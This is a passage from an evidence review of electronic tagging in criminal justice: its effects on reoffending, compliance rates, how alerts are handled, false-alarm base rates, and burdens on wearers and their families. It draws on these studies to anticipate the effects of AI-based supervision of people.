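The most encouraging evidence about people who would otherwise be in the community without a tag comes from two British programs. Brunton-Smith studied offenders who stayed in the community under a community order or a suspended prison term. Some also had a tagged curfew, for a median of about three or four months. Tags weren't assigned at random, so he used propensity score matching, which pairs each tagged offender with an untagged one who looked equally likely to get a tag, based on 51 characteristics including age, offense and criminal record.

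Among people on community orders, 40 percent of those who were tagged reoffended within 12 months, compared with 51 percent of matched people who were not tagged. For suspended sentences, the figures were 32 and 40 percent. These large differences include the effect of the curfew as well as the tag, because the two could not be separated in the data. Someone who has to be at home every night has fewer chances to break into a shop, even without a tag.

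Matching also can't account for differences that nobody recorded. A court might choose the tag for people who have a stable home and a patient partner and would have offended less anyway. A hidden difference like that should show up in every month, whereas an effect of the tag should be concentrated in the months when people wore it. In the first month of a community order, the tagged group committed 45 percent fewer offenses than the comparison group. The gap was 37 percent in the third month and 15 percent in the twelfth, long after most tags had come off. The shrinking gap suggests that the tagged curfew prevented crime. The remaining gap could be a lasting benefit or a sign that the groups differed from the start.

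The other program used GPS tags on people leaving prison after sentences of at least a year for theft, burglary or robbery. It began in April 2021 and covered 19 police force areas by that September. Wearing the tag was compulsory for up to 12 months. Software compared wearers' movements with the times and places of reported crimes, and alerted the police when a wearer had been nearby. Sinclair and McAlonan (2025), in *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project*, matched male participants with similar men who had left prison without this tag. Within a year, 26.2 percent of the tagged men had reoffended, compared with 33.2 percent of the comparison group. The tagged men committed an average of 0.69 new offenses each, compared with 1.04 in the comparison group.

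This program resembles AI supervision more closely than a curfew does, because the tag mostly left people free to go where they liked and worked by making them easier to catch. But it helped catch very few. Under 1 percent of the crime searches placed a wearer near the scene, and only about 1 percent of those matches led to a summons or charge, around 240 cases by the end of 2024. If the tag deterred these men, it was probably because of how likely they thought they were to be caught. The location data seem to have been more useful for clearing suspects, and may have prevented some 16,000 arrests.

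The gain also took a lot of staff time. Sinclair and McAlonan estimate that about 3,360 completed tagging orders led to 235 fewer reoffenders, or one for about every 14 people tagged. Prison and probation staff spent about 140,000 hours on those orders, or nearly 600 hours per reoffender avoided, mostly on routine checks of the location portal. AI could presumably do much of that checking.

The evidence for alcohol tags on people leaving prison is weaker so far. An interim evaluation found no significant effect on how many went back to prison for breaking their conditions, according to the National Audit Office. Results for GPS tags in New Zealand are more encouraging. In a study by Hawkes, Sellbom and Gilmour (2023), described by Sinclair and McAlonan, men on GPS tags committed significantly fewer violent and non-violent offenses over two years than matched men under other kinds of monitoring.

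### Why the pooled result depends on the outcome

The latest version of the review by Belur and colleagues pooled 18 studies and found no significant effect overall, but that average hides differences between the studies. Brunton-Smith reports that four showed a significant fall in reoffending and two showed a significant rise.

The review reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of reoffending are the chance that someone reoffends divided by the chance that they don't, and here a ratio above 1 favors the tag. For tags used as an alternative to prison, Sinclair and McAlonan give a ratio of 1.41, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.08 to 1.85. If half of a group would reoffend after prison, that ratio means about 41 percent would do so after a tag. The ratio is 1.46 for tags fitted after release from prison (interval 0.83 to 2.56) and 0.88 for tags fitted before sentence (interval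 0.52 to 1.48). Both of these intervals include 1, the ratio that would mean no effect.

The estimate for people leaving prison is slightly higher than the one for people who avoided it, and differs mainly in being less certain. Only the pretrial estimate points towards more offending, and it is too imprecise to support a conclusion. These figures therefore don't support the common reading that tags work when used instead of prison and fail elsewhere.

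The choice of outcome matters at least as much. The College of Policing, which summarizes an earlier version of the review with 17 studies, notes that the seven studies of reconviction or reimprisonment showed a significant reduction, while those that counted rearrests or parole violations showed no significant difference. One likely reason is that, as in Cook County, a tag raises the chance that police will link its wearer to a crime, so rearrests can hold steady while crime falls. Counts of parole violations are even more sensitive to monitoring, because some violations, such as being out after curfew, would often go unnoticed without it. Reconviction is a better measure of crime because it requires a court to find that someone committed an offense, but it still depends partly on detection. The studies also differ in their programs and countries, so the outcome measure may not account for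 the whole difference.

Two differences help to reconcile the Chicago and British results. Rivera counted new cases, including those for breaking the rules of the tag, while the British evaluations counted proven offenses. The British offenders had also been convicted already, and between a third and a half of people in the untagged groups reoffended within a year, so there was far more crime to prevent than in Chicago.

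### After the tag comes off

A separate analysis by Brunton-Smith (2025), with the same main title, followed people sentenced between 2014 and 2018 and grouped their reconvictions by when the offense took place. People typically wore the tag for the first 83 days of a community order or the first 140 days of a suspended sentence.

| When the offense took place | Community order, tagged | Community order, untagged | Suspended sentence, tagged | Suspended sentence, untagged |
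|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the tag was typically on | 17% | 22% | 15% | 18% |
| At any time during the order | 24% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| In the 12 months after the order ended | 39% | 38% | 30% | 33% |

For community orders, the gap grew from five points at the end of the typical tagging period to seven at the end of the order, so some of the benefit may have outlasted the tag while people were still answering to a probation officer. The gap disappeared once the order was over. For suspended sentences, a gap of three points remained in the following year.

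These last figures may understate the effect of tagging. More people in the untagged groups offended during their orders, and some may have gone to prison for it, which would have kept them from offending in the year after. The National Audit Office found in July 2026 that the Ministry of Justice's evaluations do not support firm conclusions about long-term effects or about which groups benefit most. There is little randomized evidence, but it points to a short-lived effect. Brunton-Smith cites a trial by Lapham and colleagues (2007) in which tagging reduced drunk-driving offenses significantly, but only for a time.

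Brunton-Smith suggests that tagging may lose some of its effect while people are still wearing the tag. In his data on suspended sentences, the reduction in offending was concentrated in the first two months, although people typically wore the tag for about four. Wearers might get used to the device, or learn that small breaches have no consequences.

By contrast, the ten-year benefits in Sweden and the five-to-eight-year benefits in New South Wales come from studies in which the tag kept people out of prison. When a tag only added surveillance for people already living in the community, most of the measured benefit came while they were wearing it or soon after.

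### What to expect when the alternative is freedom

For people who face no prison sentence, the relevant studies are the smaller group that looked at offenders and defendants who would otherwise have been in the community without a tag.

The evidence suggests that AI supervision, while it is running, should reduce minor misconduct that it can detect reliably and that people can easily give up. The British theft program and Rivera's estimates for low-level crime both support this. It should do much less about serious crime. Most of the improvement should fade when supervision stops, and some may fade sooner. If the penalties are milder than prison, the effect would probably be weaker still.

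The benefit per person should also be very small where few people would offend without monitoring. The theft program cut reoffending by about a fifth, close to the reduction assumed in the earlier base-rate example, so that example's estimate of one person kept from offending for every 1,000 monitored is a reasonable guess.

Attendance at appointments is likely to improve most, but simple reminders may achieve much of that without continuous monitoring. Recorded wrongdoing could well rise, as new cases did in Cook County. An employer or agency that judged the system by its count of incidents could then conclude that people needed closer supervision, even if their conduct had improved.

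## Do wearers comply, and what happens to the alerts?

An agency must define an incident before it can judge monitoring by the number of incidents. Officials use "compliance" to mean keeping the device on and charged, obeying the rules it checks, or finishing the order without going back to jail. A person can do one of these and fail at another. For example, a man might charge his tag every night, come home late twice a week and still finish his order because nobody acted on the late returns.

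### Keeping the device on

Wearers can't comply until their tag is fitted, which often takes longer than it should in England and Wales. According to the National Audit Office, Serco, which fits the tags, tagged only 45 percent of adults within the standard two attempts in 2025. From January to April 2026 it tagged 62 percent. Some people were out when the fitters called, some refused the tag, and some orders reached Serco late or with a mistake in the address.

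The October 2026 report by the Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates found the same problem. Inspectors looked at 180 cases and judged that only 55 percent of GPS and curfew tags were fitted promptly, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late*. About one person in five waited more than two weeks. In nearly one case in ten, nobody had assigned equipment even five months after monitoring should have begun. While they wait for a tag, people may have to stay at home for long periods. Fitting tags in prison before release would avoid much of the delay, and six prisons were still doing this when the inspectors visited, although the pilot had formally ended.

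HM Prison and Probation Service does not know how many people it is failing to monitor. In March 2026 it was reviewing about 8,900 cases in which someone had an active tagging order but no tag, which was 24 percent of everyone who should have had one. This figure does not measure how many wearers removed their tags, because some of the orders had ended and staff had left them open by mistake.

The figure also leaves out the people mentioned earlier whose devices had been disconnected for two weeks or more, perhaps because they had stopped charging them. The June 2026 clean-up of the records showed that some of their orders had also expired. The service regards 15 percent of people being unmonitored as tolerable and accepts that the real level is probably higher. It told the National Audit Office that it checks whether serious new offenses by people on probation are linked to monitoring failures,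 and that it has not seen an increase in linked offenses.

None of these figures measures how many people cut off or abandon a working tag, because they mix what wearers do with the supplier's delays and the courts' typing errors.

### Keeping the rules

Alcohol tags have the most favorable compliance figure. In June 2026, they detected neither alcohol nor tampering on 98.3 percent of the days people wore them, according to Solicitor News.

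That rate is per day, and the share of wearers who never have an alert must be lower. Someone with the longest possible drinking ban, 120 days, would have an alert on about two of them if he matched the average (120 × 0.017 = 2.04). If alerts fell on people at random, only about 13 percent of wearers would get through 120 days without one (0.983^120 ≈ 0.13). The real share is almost certainly higher, because a few heavy drinkers probably account for many of the alerts. Still, a figure of 98 percent compliance can be accurate even if a large share of wearers slip at least once.

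For curfews and GPS conditions, the closest substitute for a compliance rate is the number of alerts from all types of tag. A review for the Ministry of Justice, cited by the National Audit Office, put this at between 530,000 and 3 million a year. Across roughly 28,000 people, that is between one alert per person every 19 days and about two a week. With a range that wide, the service can't tell how well wearers keep the rules.

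### Completing the order

*Pretrial Electronic Monitoring in Los Angeles County* covers two monitoring programs that the county has run for defendants awaiting trial, using records Virani obtained through public-records requests. In the older program, the completion rate fell from 89 percent in 2016 to 65 percent in 2020. In the newer one, which started in June 2020, only 45 percent of that year's participants completed it.

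People who failed a program generally went back to jail. The recorded reasons for failure differ greatly between programs.

| Reason for failure | Older program, 2020 | Newer program, June 2020 to October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliance | 95 (94%) | 34 (7%) |
| Absconding | 1 (1%) | 175 (38%) |
| New arrest | 5 (5%) | 57 (12%) |
| Missed court date | no such category | 202 (43%) |

Virani describes the failures in the 94 percent as essentially technical violations, such as leaving home too early or failing to report a change of schedule. But the 94 percent is a share of 101 people who failed in one program in one year, and the newer program's figures are very different.

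Differences in how the programs recorded and reported violations probably explain much of the contrast. The older program had no category for missed court dates, so staff may have filed some of them under non-compliance. Its contract with participants also provided for reporting any violation to the court, while under the newer program's manual, staff were to handle minor and moderate violations themselves, for example with a reprimand. "Absconding" is also ambiguous, since in both programs it could mean that staff had been unable to locate someone for four hours during a curfew. Virani points out that such an absence could have many harmless explanations, and suggests that staff in the newer program may have been less forgiving about it.

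In both programs, few people failed because police had arrested them for a new offense. That finding is safer to rely on than the 94 percent figure, but other failures can still be serious. A missed court date, for example, defeats one of the main purposes of monitoring defendants, which is to get them to court.

The number of rules also matters. Participants in the older program had to stay at home unless they had permission to go out. They had to charge the device for an hour every morning and every night without falling asleep. To change their schedule, they had to phone the case manager 24 hours ahead, on a weekday between ten and four, so anyone whose Monday shift changed over the weekend was too late. The median stay was at least 71 days. A person who kept every rule on 99 days out of 100 would have about an even chance of getting through 71 days without a violation (0.99^71 ≈ 0.49).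 Over six months, the chance would be about one in six.

### What happens to an alert

The review for the Ministry of Justice allows a rough reconstruction of what happens after an alert in England and Wales. The ranges are wide because the data are poor.

| Stage | Out of every 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Alerts caused by software errors | 30 to 100 |
| Alerts that lead to a breach pack | 100 to 500 |
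| Breach packs with a recorded outcome | 20 to 135 |
| Recorded outcomes other than "no further action" | about 10 to 70 |

The last row is based on nearly half of recorded outcomes being "no further action". So somebody is known to have acted on between 1 and 7 percent of alerts. The true share could be higher, because officials recorded no outcome for about three-quarters of the breach packs, and some of those may have ended in a warning or an arrest.

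Most of the discarded alerts were probably accurate readings of harmless events, since software errors account for at most a tenth of all alerts. Black Country Radio's *Police to reduce enforcement of minor tag breaches*, which carries a Sky News report from October 2026, gives the examples of a wearer who has gone to hospital and one who has stepped just outside the boundary of his home. In both cases the tag correctly detected that the wearer was out of bounds, but someone still had to find out why.

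"No further action" is just as ambiguous, because the officer may have heard a good explanation or may not have had time to pursue the matter. Police told the National Audit Office that when they brought people back to court for breaking bail conditions, the court often imposed the same conditions again. The auditors could not check this because neither the ministry nor the courts service routinely analyzes those outcomes.

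The delays begin before an official sees the file. Serco now usually sends the details of a breach within the 29 to 53 hours its contract allows, but in most months between August 2024 and July 2025 it sent fewer than half of its breach notifications within the limits that now apply. Probation staff at one office complained that the breach packs were long and hard to interpret. Under national guidance, administrators are supposed to remind the probation officer if nobody has recorded an outcome after five days.

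The system also doesn't sort urgent cases from trivial ones very well. On a visit to one police force, the auditors saw that breaches in which high-risk offenders had gone unmonitored for significant periods often seemed to get similar treatment to short gaps and technical faults. The October joint inspection also examined how the police respond to bail breaches. It made 30 recommendations to chief constables, the national police lead for monitoring, the ministry, and the prison and probation service.

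London's Metropolitan Police has begun to limit which tag breaches it acts on. Its commissioner says officers deal with "over 100 tag breaches a day". Under a pilot that runs until spring 2027, officers still review every notification, but they do not act on a late return or flat battery of less than an hour unless the wearer poses a particular risk. The force expects this to cut the breaches that need police action by more than 15 percent. The government says the pilot covers people on court bail.

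This is a sensible use of scarce officers, but it means that a 19:00 curfew for a low-risk defendant in London now effectively starts at 20:00, and some defendants will find that out. The pressure on officers is likely to grow. The Ministry of Justice estimated in September 2025 that up to 22,000 more people a year would need tags from 2027, and police forces say they have had no extra money for the work.

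An attack in Chicago shows how much can depend on the response. In November 2025 a man set a young woman on fire on a train. The man charged was awaiting trial for an earlier assault, and a judge had put him on electronic monitoring although prosecutors wanted him in jail. Press reports said he had broken his curfew several times in the days before the attack. If so, the monitor had detected all it could, and the failure was that nobody took him into custody in time.

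But those alerts gave little warning of the attack, because late returns are common and hardly any precede an attack on a stranger. A court that jailed every defendant after several late returns might well have prevented this attack, but it would also have jailed a great many people who would never have done anything more serious.

### Does the sensor or the penalty change behavior?

If officials act on so few alerts, the tag might change behavior mainly because wearers expect consequences. Two American programs tried to make those consequences certain.

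Under South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety program, which began in 2005, people arrested for drunk driving or another alcohol-related offense take a breath test twice a day or wear an alcohol bracelet. An officer runs each breath test in person, so anyone who fails is taken to jail within minutes, usually for a day or two. Kilmer and colleagues (2013), in *Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring With Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations*, compared counties that had adopted the program with counties that had not yet adopted it. Adoption cut repeat arrests for drunk driving by 12 percent and arrests for domestic violence by 9 percent, while the evidence on traffic crashes was mixed. Those figures cover everyone in a county, including people who never took a test, so the effect on participants must have been larger.

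Hawaii's HOPE program applied the same idea mainly to drug use. A judge warned probationers that every violation would bring a short stay in jail. They had to phone a hotline each weekday morning to learn whether they had a drug test that day. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reported a trial that randomly assigned 493 probationers to HOPE or ordinary probation. Within a year, police had arrested 21 percent of the HOPE group for a new crime, compared with 47 percent of the ordinary probation group. HOPE probationers failed 13 percent of their drug tests, compared with 46 percent for the other group, and missed 9 percent of their appointments, compared with 23 percent.

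The Hawaiian results did not hold up elsewhere. *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) followed about 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Courts there kept fairly closely to the Hawaiian model, but HOPE did not reduce rearrests overall.

Both programs increased sensing and response together, so neither separates their effects. The Hawaiian trial comes closest, because ordinary probationers there also took drug tests, though less often and with more notice, and their officers tended to let violations pile up before acting. Detection without consequences had evidently not kept them off drugs. The later trial suggests that prompt consequences are not enough to reduce crime either. One possible explanation for both findings is that swift penalties get people to follow the particular rule being checked, but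 reduce crime only where breaking that rule is a major cause of it, as drinking is of drunk driving and missing appointments probably is not of burglary.

Officials in England and Wales respond slowly and inconsistently to breaches, but the evaluations described earlier still found less reoffending among people with tags. The belief that someone is watching must therefore explain some of the reduction, at least for a time. Nobody has directly tested whether that belief fades because wearers learn how rarely small breaches have consequences. That would require a trial in which everyone wore the same tag and officials responded immediately to breaches by a randomly chosen group.

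Authorities can sometimes respond quickly to a breach without a sensor. According to EconoTimes, a survivor of domestic abuse told the Guardian that she had reported two breaches by her former partner, and that he was recalled to prison for 56 days after each. He came out again in October 2026 without the GPS tag that a police liaison officer had told her to expect.

### How many alerts would be right?

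Swift penalties are fair only if the alerts behind them are accurate, and accuracy depends heavily on how common the targeted conduct is. The share of alerts that are right is

(d × r) ÷ (d × r + f × (1 − r)).

Here r is the chance that a given person commits an offense on a given day, d is the share of offenses that trigger an alert, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an offense. A person-day is one person monitored for one day.

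The following inputs are invented. Suppose a system detects 90 percent of offenses and raises one false alarm per 10,000 person-days. One group is the 27,847 people on tags in England and Wales in June 2026, who commit one offense per 100 person-days. The other is 50 million adults, who commit one offense per 100,000 person-days. In the lower part of the table, only the false-alarm rate changes, rising to one per 100 person-days.

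| Each day | 27,847 tagged people | 50 million adults |
|---|---|---|
| Offenses | 278 | 500 |
| Correct alerts | 251 | 450 |
| False alarms at 1 per 10,000 | 3 | 5,000 |
| **Share of alerts that are right** | **99%** | **8%** |
| False alarms at 1 per 100 | 276 | 500,000 |
| **Share of alerts that are right** | **48%** | **0.09%** |

The device is the same in both columns. An official who learned to trust its alerts on offenders, where 99 in 100 were right, would be wrong 11 times out of 12 if they trusted its alerts on the general population in the same way.

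The better false-alarm rate in the example, one per 10,000 person-days, is also optimistic compared with present tags. Software errors cause between 3 and 10 percent of the alerts in England and Wales, or between 16,000 and 300,000 a year. Over about 10 million person-days, that is roughly 16 to 300 per 10,000. Recognizing a threat or a fraud is also much harder than monitoring a curfew, which only requires detecting whether a tag is near a box in the hallway, although the software could draw on far more information to rule out innocent explanations.

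An innocent person would have a false alarm about once every 27 years if the rate were one per 10,000 days, and three or four times a year if it were one per 100 days.

Human review would help less than it might seem. If each alert took five minutes to check, the worst case in the table would need about 5,200 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. A large country could afford that. But only about one alert in 1,100 would be real, so each reviewer would see a real offense about once in 12 shifts, after dismissing more than a thousand false alerts, and by then would probably no longer be looking closely.

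An institution could get more accurate alerts by making the system less sensitive, but it would then miss more offenses. It could also monitor for a more common offense. Suppose an employer bans phones at work and staff break the ban on one person-day in 20. Even with one false alarm per 100 person-days, 83 percent of alerts would be right. Alerts from the same technology are therefore fairly reliable for petty rules and very unreliable for rare serious crimes, which are the main argument for watching everyone.

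The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. A mistaken reminder to take a break from driving wastes a few seconds, but a mistaken report to the police can lead to someone losing their job, even if an officer later marks the case "no further action".

### Fast penalties need accurate alerts

Ordinary people under AI supervision would probably follow simple rules on most days, provided that sensors can check those rules reliably and breaking them has a prompt consequence. Many would still fail at some point, because under continuous monitoring every day is a new chance to slip, but few of the recorded failures would be crimes.

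AI supervision would probably produce more alerts than staff could judge. Some institutions would then stop acting on minor breaches, as the police in London have, and the effect on behavior would weaken as people noticed. Others would let the software impose penalties. Those penalties would be as quick as South Dakota's, but no officer would have witnessed the breach, as one does there when a person fails a breath test.

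Automatic penalties for rare and serious offenses would fall mostly on innocent people unless false alarms became far less common than they are with tags. At the hypothetical offense rate for the 50 million adults, even getting half of the alerts right would require no more than one false alarm per person every 300 years, on average.

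## What does constant monitoring do to the people who live under it?

Someone who never sets off an alert still has to charge the tag, plan the day around a curfew and explain the tag to their children. In 1998 the American criminologists Brian Payne and Randy Gainey published interviews with 27 people under electronically monitored house arrest. The wearers described lost overtime pay, arguments at home, an uncomfortable strap and embarrassment at being seen with it. Some found it painful to watch other people come and go freely. They also valued being close to their partners and children, which prison would have prevented.

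*Punitiveness of electronic monitoring* (Richter, Ryser and Hostettler, 2021) reviewed that study and 28 other articles, and sorted the burdens into six kinds: lost autonomy, obstacles to work, strained relationships, mental distress, cost and physical discomfort. For predicting the effects of AI supervision, the cause of each burden matters more than its kind. The cause can be the device, the confinement, the threat of a penalty or the watching itself. AI supervision through a phone would need no strap and might not confine people to their homes, but it would still watch them and might still punish them.

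### The strap and the battery

The most detailed figures come from San Francisco, where Smith and Robson interviewed 66 people for *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2022). Judges had put them on monitors for an average of 12 months while they awaited trial. Forty-two percent reported physical effects, mostly swelling, rashes and nerve damage around the ankle, though the figure includes six people who gained or lost weight. In Britain, Women in Prison's *Does electronic monitoring (tagging) work for women?* (2026) describes tags that fitted women badly and got in the way of clothes and exercise. One woman saw a doctor because the tag was rubbing her skin so badly.

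Much of the shame also comes from the device, because other people can see it and sometimes hear it beep. One mother in San Francisco told her daughter that she wore the monitor to help her stop smoking. Jobseekers there said employers lost interest once they noticed the device. Nacro (2025), a British charity that works with people leaving prison, told a House of Lords committee that many wearers feel stigma and shame. An app would spare people most of this, unless only some people were monitored and others could find out who they were.

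Charging is harder to classify, because the device creates the chore but the penalty for failing to do it makes it a source of worry. In San Francisco, 43 percent of those interviewed had trouble keeping the monitor charged. It had no battery display, only beeps and vibrations, and one wearer said he sometimes needed one charge a day and sometimes three. Among people without secure housing, 64 percent had trouble, compared with 38 percent of the rest. One homeless man could not charge his monitor or his phone, so he missed the calls telling him to report, and the authorities took him back into custody.

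A phone-based system would have the same problem. If supervision were compulsory, a flat battery would leave a gap in the record that the phone's owner might have to explain.

### Choosing between the rules and a job

Of the 66 people in San Francisco, four quit their jobs and three were fired because of difficulties with monitoring. Another seven decided not to look for work while on the monitor. Some people under the strictest supervision had less than two hours a week for errands, and they had to submit documents and get approval to attend a job interview outside that time. Someone offered an interview for the next day might have to ask the employer to reschedule.

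For people already in work, the conflict could recur every week. Couriers for delivery apps earned most late in the evening, when some of them had to be home, and a few broke curfew to take those shifts. In another case, the monitor was wrong. A man with a job at Tesla said he had gone to work in Fremont for six months, but officials told him the monitor had never placed him there. His supervisor confirmed that he had been at work, but he said nobody corrected the record or replaced the device. He quit because he was afraid the false record would send him to jail.

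Smith and Robson cite an earlier and larger inquiry, a 2011 US Justice Department report, in which 22 percent of the monitored workers interviewed said they had lost a job because of the tag. About a third of those blamed lost signals, which could force a worker to stop mid-task to deal with an alert.

But most of the conflict with work seems to come from rigid schedules, which a tag doesn't require. According to Richter and colleagues, wearers did not report these problems in Belgium, where officials let them work overtime, change shifts and start late. AI supervision without a fixed timetable would avoid most of these problems. A system that treated any unusual movement as suspicious would bring them back for people with irregular jobs, even without a formal curfew.

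The schedule can also interfere with ordinary life in ways its designers probably never considered. Officials in San Francisco refused to let a man with a bad toothache see a dentist because he had not sent documents beforehand. Another man had permission to leave the city for two days for the birth of his child. He stayed away for three, and the authorities reported him for non-compliance, though they later dropped the matter.

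### What families take on

When a tag confines someone to home, the people who live with them take on extra work. In the studies that Richter and colleagues reviewed, relatives ran errands for the wearer and rearranged their work and hobbies around the monitoring. Belgian partners and housemates described becoming assistants and controllers, and some people felt guilty about going out while the wearer had to stay in.

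The threat of prison also affects the families of people who are tagged. A woman whom Women in Prison calls Sarah said that "being on tag affects your family as though they are prisoners as well". Her relatives grew anxious as five o'clock approached, in case she was late, and there was panic whenever someone came to the door.

Monitoring does not harm every family. Wearers in New Zealand and Belgium said that enforced evenings at home gave them more time with their families and helped rebuild relationships after prison. In San Francisco, about one person in eight had relationships that monitoring did not seem to affect, either because they were very strong or because there was little to lose. In the Justice Department's 2011 report, almost half of the wearers thought monitoring had harmed their relationships, while 89 percent of probation officers had seen it change wearers' relationships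 for the worse. The officers' figure can be higher because an officer with dozens of cases needs to have seen only a few families in trouble to say yes.

### Worry about the penalty

Almost three-quarters of the people interviewed in San Francisco said the conditions of monitoring had caused or worsened depression, anxiety, isolation, stress or similar states. They were describing all the conditions together, so the figure doesn't show how much each of the four causes contributed. Some of the distress clearly came from confinement. In New Zealand, young people on home detention felt bored, depressed and trapped, while older people and those with young children found things to do around the house and did not report these feelings.

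The threat of punishment seems to have a separate effect. Wearers in Belgium and Norway, who were free to go out at set times, said the constant possibility of being sent back to prison was stressful. In San Francisco, the worry could be out of proportion to the risk. Officials gave most people who failed to charge their monitors only a warning, and trouble with charging was less closely linked to a non-compliance report than trouble with any other rule that applied to everyone. But wearers often could not tell which lapses mattered. One man, describing the charging rule, kept asking what would happen if the battery fell too low and whether he would get in trouble.

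### Guessing where the limits are

The study from China by Meng and colleagues, introduced earlier, shows how people respond to this uncertainty. The researchers interviewed 26 people serving sentences in the community, all with at least three months' recent experience of monitoring, and 12 officials who reviewed the records or decided how to respond to them. Most of the 26 wore GPS ankle monitors. The researchers asked them to reconstruct particular events, such as a record they hadn't expected or a moment when they didn't know whether the system would flag them.

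The wearers knew many of the formal rules, such as their curfew, but often did not know how the system turned their movements into data or how an official would judge a borderline case. GPS drift could show someone outside a boundary they had not crossed, and the recorded time of arrival depended on where the system placed "home". So wearers tried to work out the unwritten limits, including how far a location might drift, how early they should return and how often they had to charge the device.

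Some tested their guesses by standing near the edge of the permitted area to see how their recorded position drifted, changing their check-in times slightly, or watching the battery to learn how low it could go. Meng and colleagues interpret this mainly as an effort to make the system predictable rather than preparation for breaking the rules.

Wearers responded in different ways. Some drew maps of safe places, set reminders on their phones, avoided known signal blind spots and kept their own records of where they had been. Others stayed well away from the boundary, went home much earlier than they had to and took photos to prove their location. Some became so cautious that they gave up ordinary activities. Others stopped trying to understand the system because its penalties seemed arbitrary, and a few openly disputed its records.

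The officials were more tolerant than the wearers realized. When someone crossed a boundary, officials considered how far and for how long, and whether GPS was unreliable there, since underground garages and dense buildings could block the signal. They might ignore a single late return, and usually watched, phoned the person or asked for evidence before escalating. The wearers saw only the records and outcomes, so they often thought the system was automatic and unforgiving.

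Officials sometimes read repeated small delays as a sign of a bad attitude or rising risk. A wearer who shifts his check-in time by a few minutes to learn the rules produces the same pattern, so an honest attempt to understand the system could make him look more dangerous.

Monitoring also becomes more restrictive than officials intend when they don't tell wearers how much leeway they have. If officials overlook delays of up to 15 minutes, but a cautious wearer who doesn't know this gets home an hour early every day, he loses an hour a day that no rule required him to give up. Officials could tell him about the 15 minutes, but some wearers would then treat the later time as the real curfew, as may happen with the hour's grace in London. Institutions therefore have a reason to keep their limits vague, which restricts the most anxious people the most.

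The study gives no counts, so it can't show how common any of these responses is, and it relies on what people remembered. It covered a single country's corrections system, and the researchers recruited people through corrections channels and personal referrals. Still, the behavior requires only that people face an automated record, a penalty that matters to them and a limit they can't see, and none of these is peculiar to offenders.

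### The effect of being watched

It is hard to tell how much the watching itself hurts, because wearers are almost never watched without also facing a possible penalty. One clue is that wearers in the review by Richter and colleagues rated problems with work as worse than problems with privacy. But "privacy" included things like limits on the length of phone calls, and people who have just left a cell may expect little privacy.

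Some people on monitors in San Francisco did object to being watched, or at least to what it implied about them. One said he felt as though somebody else owned him. Another said he felt like cattle, because people who had never met or spoken to him would make life-changing decisions based partly on how he performed on the monitor. His complaint would be stronger against a system in which software made the first judgement.

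A GPS tag can't hear an argument with a partner or read a message to a doctor, so the evidence on tagging probably understates how much people would mind being watched by an AI system that can do both.

### Why most wearers still prefer a tag to prison

Most people choose an electronic tag over prison. In Wood and Grasmick's 1999 survey of 415 offenders, 14 percent declined monitoring as a way to avoid 8 or 12 months in prison, and 22 percent declined it as a way to avoid four months. In a later and larger survey, inmates with full-time responsibility for children had nearly twice the odds of preferring a tag. One person interviewed in San Francisco said that monitoring, despite its shame, "beats jail any day of the week ten times over".

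Not everyone prefers monitoring to prison. Richter and colleagues report that Black Americans often see monitoring as more punitive than incarceration. They expect officials to enforce its rules unfairly, which makes it less predictable than a prison term. For people who expect this, a lighter restriction can be worse than a heavier one if they can't predict how it will be enforced.

Some wearers say they benefited from being tagged. In a survey reported in Nacro's *Enhancing the rehabilitative impact of electronic monitoring* (2025), 38 percent said the tag had helped them stay on track, 36 percent said it had not, and a third had experienced faults. A few people with addictions in San Francisco said monitoring had given them extra motivation to stop using drugs. A woman there who had thought about attacking her abuser held back because she feared more legal trouble, and said that in retrospect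 the monitor had probably kept her sane. These accounts fit the College of Policing's suggestion that a tag gives people a reason to stay away from trouble.

Nacro's *Electronic monitoring briefing* describes someone who asked to keep the tag after their license period ended. Probation staff refused, and the person went back to crime the day after the tag came off. One case proves little, but it matches the evaluations in which most of the benefit faded once monitoring ended. It also supports letting people choose supervision, since this person knew what the tag was doing for them and wanted to keep it.

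The preference for tags over prison doesn't carry over to people who would otherwise be free. People in San Francisco who compared the tag with jail tended to speak well of it, while those who compared it with release without a tag were much more negative. Similarly, Payne and Gainey found in 1999 that students tended to rate the conditions of monitoring as more punitive than wearers did. Richter and colleagues suggest that the students were comparing the tag with their own free lives. Most people under AI supervision would make the same comparison.

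### How much the interviews can prove

Most of this evidence comes from small groups of people describing their own experience. *The Experience of Electronic Monitoring and the Implications for Effective Use* (Fitzalan Howard, 2020), a synthesis of research on what monitoring is like for wearers, covered six publications based on only five studies. Later work has used much the same method. PRS's *A Perspective Of People On Probation* (2022) drew on 42 wearers, and Nacro surveyed 48 in 2025. However, official bodies are asking wearers about their experience more often. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Effective Practice* (2026), published with the October inspection, includes a video for probation staff based on the charity User Voice's survey of wearers.

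Studies like these can uncover problems that officials have overlooked, but they are poor at measuring harm because they have no comparison group. The people in San Francisco were awaiting trial, and many were monitored during the pandemic. Forty-two percent had both a mental health disorder and a substance use disorder. A similar group without monitors would also have reported a great deal of anxiety, so we can't tell from the "almost three-quarters" figure how much the monitors added. The sample was not random, and people with a grievance may have been more eager to take part. On the other hand, Smith and Robson think the pandemic made monitoring easier than usual for some people, since court hearings moved online and everyone else was staying at home too.

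The Swedish register studies have proper comparison groups, but they compare tagging with prison. That is why tagging could improve employment there while causing people in San Francisco to lose their jobs. Tagging had no effect on mortality or suicide in Sweden, but these outcomes are so rare that a tag could make thousands of people anxious without changing them.

A better test would use differences between judges, as Rivera did in Chicago. Researchers could link defendants' court records to antidepressant prescriptions and emergency department visits, then compare defendants who were tagged with those whom similar courts released without a tag. This would measure the combined effect of the device, the curfew and the threat of penalties. To isolate the effect of the threat, researchers would need to vary the penalties while keeping everything else the same.

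These studies mainly cover defendants and offenders, so the evidence applies less directly to migrants. A migrant may not know when the case will end and may fear deportation, so distress could well be greater. Figures from people on bail can't show how much greater.

### What to expect without the ankle tag

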